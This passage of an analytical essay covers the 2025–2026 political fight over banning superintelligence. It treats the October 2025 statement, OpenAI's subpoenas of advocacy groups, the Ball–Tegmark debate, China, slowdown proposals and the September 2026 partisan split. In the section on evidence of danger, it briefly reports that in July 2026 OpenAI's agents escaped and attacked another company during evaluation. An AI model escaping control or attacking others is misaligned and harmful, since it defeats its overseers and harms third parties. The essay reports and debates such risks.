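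Some researchers on the left complain instead that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this argument in March 2023 in reply to the institute's pause letter, before any of the three documents existed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded a month before the October 2025 statement, Ball said that people who fear AI catastrophe are "more at home on the political right" than on the left. He argued that progressive AI ethicists dislike technology companies too much to believe the companies are about to do anything so significant. This is an opponent's account of their motives, but if it is accurate, they would lose nothing from a ban on superintelligence and might object only to the publicity it gives the companies.

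Amba Kak, who helps lead the AI Now Institute, which has advocated AI regulation, worries more about who writes the rules. In the institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*, she argues that public fear has made it untenable for technology executives to oppose all regulation, so they are putting themselves "in the driver's seat" instead. Bannon has made a similar complaint.

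### The companies and OpenAI's subpoenas

O'Brien (2025) wrote for the Associated Press that the October 2025 statement was aimed at companies like Google, OpenAI and Meta. The heads of the largest AI companies did not sign it, but this does not mean they opposed it. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* points out that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis have said they would slow down if they could, and that Dario Amodei has wished for more time.

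Leading the Future, an industry political fund whose supporters include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, had raised more than $100 million by autumn 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that the fund warned of a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and create a patchwork of regulation. The fund targeted state law. The Hindustan Times credits opponents such as Leading the Future with weakening the AI laws that California and New York adopted in late 2025, which required companies to report safety incidents but contained no bans.

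OpenAI came into direct conflict with the Future of Life Institute while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk. As part of its defence, the company sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to groups that had criticised it. By 20 October 2025, at least seven non-profits had disclosed receiving one, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, a report in The Verge. They included the Future of Life Institute and Ekō, which later ran its own copy of the institute's petition. The statement was published two days after the report, so its publication cannot have prompted the subpoenas.

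The best-documented case is that of Encode, an advocacy group with three full-time employees. According to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025), OpenAI separately subpoenaed the group and its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, in early August. *OpenAI #15* (thezvi) reproduces the requests, which OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had published. OpenAI wanted documents about any role Musk had played in Encode, any coordination with the Future of Life Institute or Meta over OpenAI, and all of Encode's funding sources. It also wanted everything Encode had on SB 53, the California AI bill that Encode was supporting at the time.

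OpenAI said it was trying to find out who was funding its critics. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon called the subpoenas a routine step to learn whether Encode was working with OpenAI's competitors. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the aim was transparency about funders who might own stakes in rival companies worth billions. This explanation is more plausible for the Future of Life Institute, whose first grant programme Musk paid for, than for Encode, which says it has never received money from him or spoken to him. OpenAI also had a far-fetched suspicion that another recipient was linked to Musk, because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The company's elderly owners had named it after the street.

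Calvin called OpenAI's subpoenas an attempt to intimidate critics. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which did not receive one, told TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted to silence its critics and discourage other non-profits (*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", even though he thought Musk was out to get the company, according to The Decoder (*OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*).

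The questions about funding fit OpenAI's account reasonably well, but the request about SB 53 doesn't, because it covered all documents about the bill, not just those that mentioned Musk. Kwon replied that lawyers normally start with broad wording and then negotiate it down. That may be true, but a group with three employees still has to pay a lawyer to negotiate. Whatever OpenAI intended, the dispute was about lawsuits, corporate structure and state regulation, with no obvious connection to party.

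### Whether China would take the lead

Ball told Tegmark that it would be "a really big cost" for the United States to slow down while others did not, although he did not treat this as his main objection. Sacks emphasized the concern more, saying that China was the only country with the talent, resources and expertise to beat America. The Los Angeles Times describes the prospect of China continuing alone as one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions.

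Supporters of a ban mostly accept the premise and conclude that the ban must bind both countries, as the MIRI agreement would. Sanders points out that Ronald Reagan, an arch-conservative, negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, a communist. Tristan Harris, who signed the October 2025 statement, says Xi Jinping personally asked for an agreement with Joe Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

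Neither precedent fully shows how to verify a ban on superintelligence. The agreement on nuclear command set up no inspections. Reagan's 1987 treaty did, but its inspectors were looking for missiles and launchers, which are easier to count than research projects. The MIRI drafters propose monitoring chips instead, because chips are physical objects.

The objection is therefore strongest against a national law such as the Sanders–Casar bill and weakest against the MIRI agreement, if China joins it. Supporters of the October 2025 statement have not had to decide whether they would want the United States to stop alone.

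### Who would control the research

Ball objected most to the statement's condition of scientific consensus. He argued that researchers cannot learn whether superintelligence is safe by speculating, and must build at least large parts of the system and test it under constraints. Under a ban, he said, only a specially approved group could do that work, "perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind", and he thought its monopoly might itself be dangerous.

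Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had thought the organisers included the condition to appeal to people like Ball.

Ball's description fits *A Narrow Path* fairly well, because that plan includes a joint research project, GUARD. The MIRI agreement includes no such project, but its inspections and limits on research would also give governments a great deal of power. Someone who fears an intrusive state has good reason to dislike either plan.

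The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can declare a goal first and design the institutions afterwards, and asked why the arrangement Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark compared the statement to early demands to ban child labour, which people made without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

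In their debate, Tegmark made a more concrete proposal, an AI agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. The law would not have to define superintelligence. A company would have to show independent experts that its system was safe enough, for instance that it would not escape control or help terrorists make biological weapons, but could choose how to meet the standard. He compared this to nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it starts building a reactor.

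Ball pointed out that the proposal was a licensing system, not a ban. He also doubted that anyone could write the standards. Aviation regulators check many specific details, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, instead of asking for proof that a plane will never crash, and nobody knows what the equivalent details are for a general AI system. He also expected the licensing agency's powers to grow, because the many established businesses and professions that AI threatens would press it to block useful products, perhaps by demanding that no model cause job losses.

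Tegmark's proposed agency is a good answer to the fear of a global monopoly, since countries regulate medicines without a global monopoly. It supports the statement he was there to defend less well, because an agency that judges one application at a time could approve a superintelligence without a broad scientific consensus and without asking whether the public wanted it.

### What people would give up

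Because superintelligence is so hard to define in law, Ball feared that a ban would also forbid a system that he did not expect to pose the dangers that worry Tegmark. The system he described has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, compressed a century of scientific progress into a decade or less, and is better at law and programming than any human. He expected something like it by about 2030. He thought regulators might in practice allow GPT-6 and then decide that GPT-7 was too frightening.

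Tegmark replied that controllable AI tools could provide most of the benefits. His examples were AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helps with drug discovery, and self-driving cars, which he believes could soon save over a million lives a year. If companies could build superintelligence safely in 20 years, he would rather wait and use such tools in the meantime than have companies rush to build it in three.

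Ball and Tegmark disagree about how much requires a general system rather than specialised tools. If specialised tools can find most of the cures, a ban would delay few of them. But 20 years is a long wait for people who are ill now if the cures depend on a system like the one Ball describes, which also speeds up AI research. Tegmark's examples are real and useful, but he chose cases where a specialised tool was enough, so they do not show how many problems need something more general.

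### How strong the evidence of danger is

Ball accepts that dangerous AI is physically possible but thinks it unlikely. He told Tegmark that he had seen no persuasive evidence of how extinction would happen "mechanically". In an earlier essay, he argued against the assumption that a superintelligence could do anything it wanted. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to that essay, argues that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity without being all-powerful, because being better than people would be enough.

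Ball would rather let society learn from experience, as it did with earlier technologies. Courts would make companies pay for harm, industries would develop standards, and governments would eventually turn those standards into law. Tegmark agreed that this had worked for cars and fire, but said that it fails when even one mistake is too many, which is why nobody may buy a hydrogen bomb. When Ball mentioned lawsuits, Tegmark replied that companies would have nobody to compensate if humans were extinct.

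Ball conceded the point about lawsuits. For rare, enormous harms he prefers safeguards at later steps, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that a person who gets instructions for making a virus from an AI still cannot obtain the materials. This works for engineered pandemics because the attacker needs a physical product. It offers much less protection against a system that does damage through hacking or persuasion.

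Ball also suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. But a company that is careful about what it releases can still cause harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked another company while OpenAI was evaluating them. California's new law did not apply, because it does not cover evaluations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The attack came nowhere near causing extinction, so Ball can still say that evidence for that risk is missing.

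### A slowdown instead of a ban

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the forecast *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* describes the plan as a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. Companies in several countries would develop superintelligence slowly and safely instead of racing in secret, and would disclose everything except their model weights so that outsiders could check their work. Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, said development should take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year.

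The proposal competes with a ban, but not everyone who wrote it opposes one. Kokotajlo, another of the six, had signed the October 2025 statement nine months earlier. He could consistently support both if he sees a managed slowdown as a way to reach the scientific consensus the statement requires.

A slowdown would let researchers study increasingly capable systems, which answers Ball's complaint that nobody can test the safety of something they are forbidden to build. But if the problem of control is still unsolved when the slowdown ends in 2040, governments will have to extend it, and companies will by then be much closer to superintelligence. Under the statement, the ban would continue without an extension.

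The proposals differ mainly in what companies may do during the delay, and less than one might expect in how long it lasts. Even if every country had adopted *A Narrow Path* on the day ControlAI published it, its 20 years would have run until 2044. A slowdown would also need Chinese cooperation and outside inspection, so the objections about China and state power apply to it too, though inspectors might have less to forbid.

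In a post discussed in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark divides the AI safety movement into people who want their own company or country to win the race to superintelligence safely and people who do not want a race at all. The AI Futures Project does not fit neatly into either camp, since it expects superintelligence to arrive but wants to stop the race.

### Party, money and beliefs about technology

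Opposition to the October 2025 statement did not follow party lines. Ball and Krishnan, who criticized it, had both worked for Trump, but Bannon, Beck and Moore, who supported it, had many Trump voters in their audiences. None of the critics who responded to the statement held elected office. Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, had also sided with the industry in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a much milder bill.

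Economic interest explains more of the opposition. Sacks and Krishnan came from venture capital, OpenAI was defending its business, and Leading the Future raises money from people who invest in AI. It explains Ball's opposition less well, since in 2025 he worked at a think tank and based his case on distrust of regulators and optimism about technology. For the others, it is hard to say whether the belief or the financial interest came first, because people usually invest in what they believe in.

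By 2026 Ball had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He and several of the company's leaders signed an open letter calling for the ability to control the pace of frontier AI, as thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI said that the world would need this ability "at some point in the future", a position that falls well short of a ban and leaves the company free to continue for now. A researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for the company, went much further than their employers and publicly supported the Sanders–Casar bill.

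The administration's opposition could still have led people to take sides on a ban by party. Ball himself warned about negative polarisation, in which people take a position mainly because their opponents hold the opposite one. Sacks made that more likely by talking of a well-funded "complex", which encouraged Republicans to judge the argument by who was paying for it.

### Trump and congressional leaders in September 2026

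In a series of posts on 14 September 2026, Trump called the risks of AI a hoax, attempts to curb AI a "SICK conspiracy", and people who wanted a slowdown "treasonists". On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned that the country would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, and said AI companies should police themselves. Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leaders in the House and Senate, called for urgent action.

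The timing of this split suggests that the ban was not its main cause, although it looks like the partisan split that had seemed likely in early 2025. Sanders and Casar had announced their bill on 3 September, eleven days before Trump's posts. In between, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said on prime-time television that he and his colleagues believed AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Amodei, Altman and Musk were also asking for more government oversight, and the July attack was still in the news. As recently as July, Axios had described the Trump administration as having just come around to the idea of AI safety.

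Johnson objected to hasty regulation, which includes far more than a ban. Jeffries and Schumer asked for action, but the Hindustan Times does not report that either endorsed a ban. Trump's insult comes closest to an attack on prohibition, because it targets people who want to slow AI down, including anyone who wants to stop superintelligence. But it applies equally to people who want a few months of safety tests.

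Trump's promise to encourage superintelligence is weaker evidence that he opposed a ban than it sounds. In the same speech he announced that government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams, a hostile source, concluded that he did not know the term already had a specific meaning. He may have been promising only to encourage AI. Even so, Republican voters could take the promise as a party cue to support what the October 2025 statement would prohibit. Casar reinforced that reading by replying that superintelligence could kill countless people "but Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it".

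Neither party was united behind its leaders. A day after Trump's "conspiracy" post, Vance told companies "building Frankenstein" to stop. The companies would probably need an exemption from competition law to agree on a pause. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that might let the government ask a court to block a model's release. Among Democrats, Barack Obama, Kamala Harris and Nancy Pelosi endorsed Project Blueprint, an effort to repair the party's relations with the technology industry and promote what Harris called "sensible" oversight. Ron Conway, the venture capitalist who funds the project, has also supported Leading the Future.

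The quarrel in September 2026 was mainly about whether and how quickly to regulate AI, and it followed a summer of incidents and warnings from inside the industry. Trump was attacking the proposals for a ban among other things, but he would probably have attacked even if there had been none. The parties may yet divide over the ban itself. Brad Carson, whose group campaigns for AI regulation with money from Anthropic, predicts that every Democratic presidential candidate in 2028 will support "a pause of some kind". If he is right, Republican candidates will have to say whether they agree with Trump or with Bannon.
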